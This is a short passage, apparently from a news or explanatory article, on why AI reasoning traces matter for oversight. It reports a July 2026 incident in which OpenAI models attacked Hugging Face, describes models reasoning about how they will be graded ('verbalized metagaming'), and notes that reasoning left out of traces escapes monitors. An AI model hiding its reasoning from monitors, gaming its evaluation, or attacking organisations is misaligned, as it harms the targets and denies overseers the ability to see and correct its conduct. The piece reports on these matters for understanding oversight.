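If models left reasoning out of their traces, people would also be unable to see rejected proposals that could serve as warnings. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading traces was one of the only ways to work out what had happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its trace about how it will be graded, but no such measure can count reasoning that the model leaves out.

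Pachocki hopes to make up for part of the loss with monitors that read activations as well as text. Those monitors would have to distinguish a proposal from a decision without a written objection showing where the model changed course.
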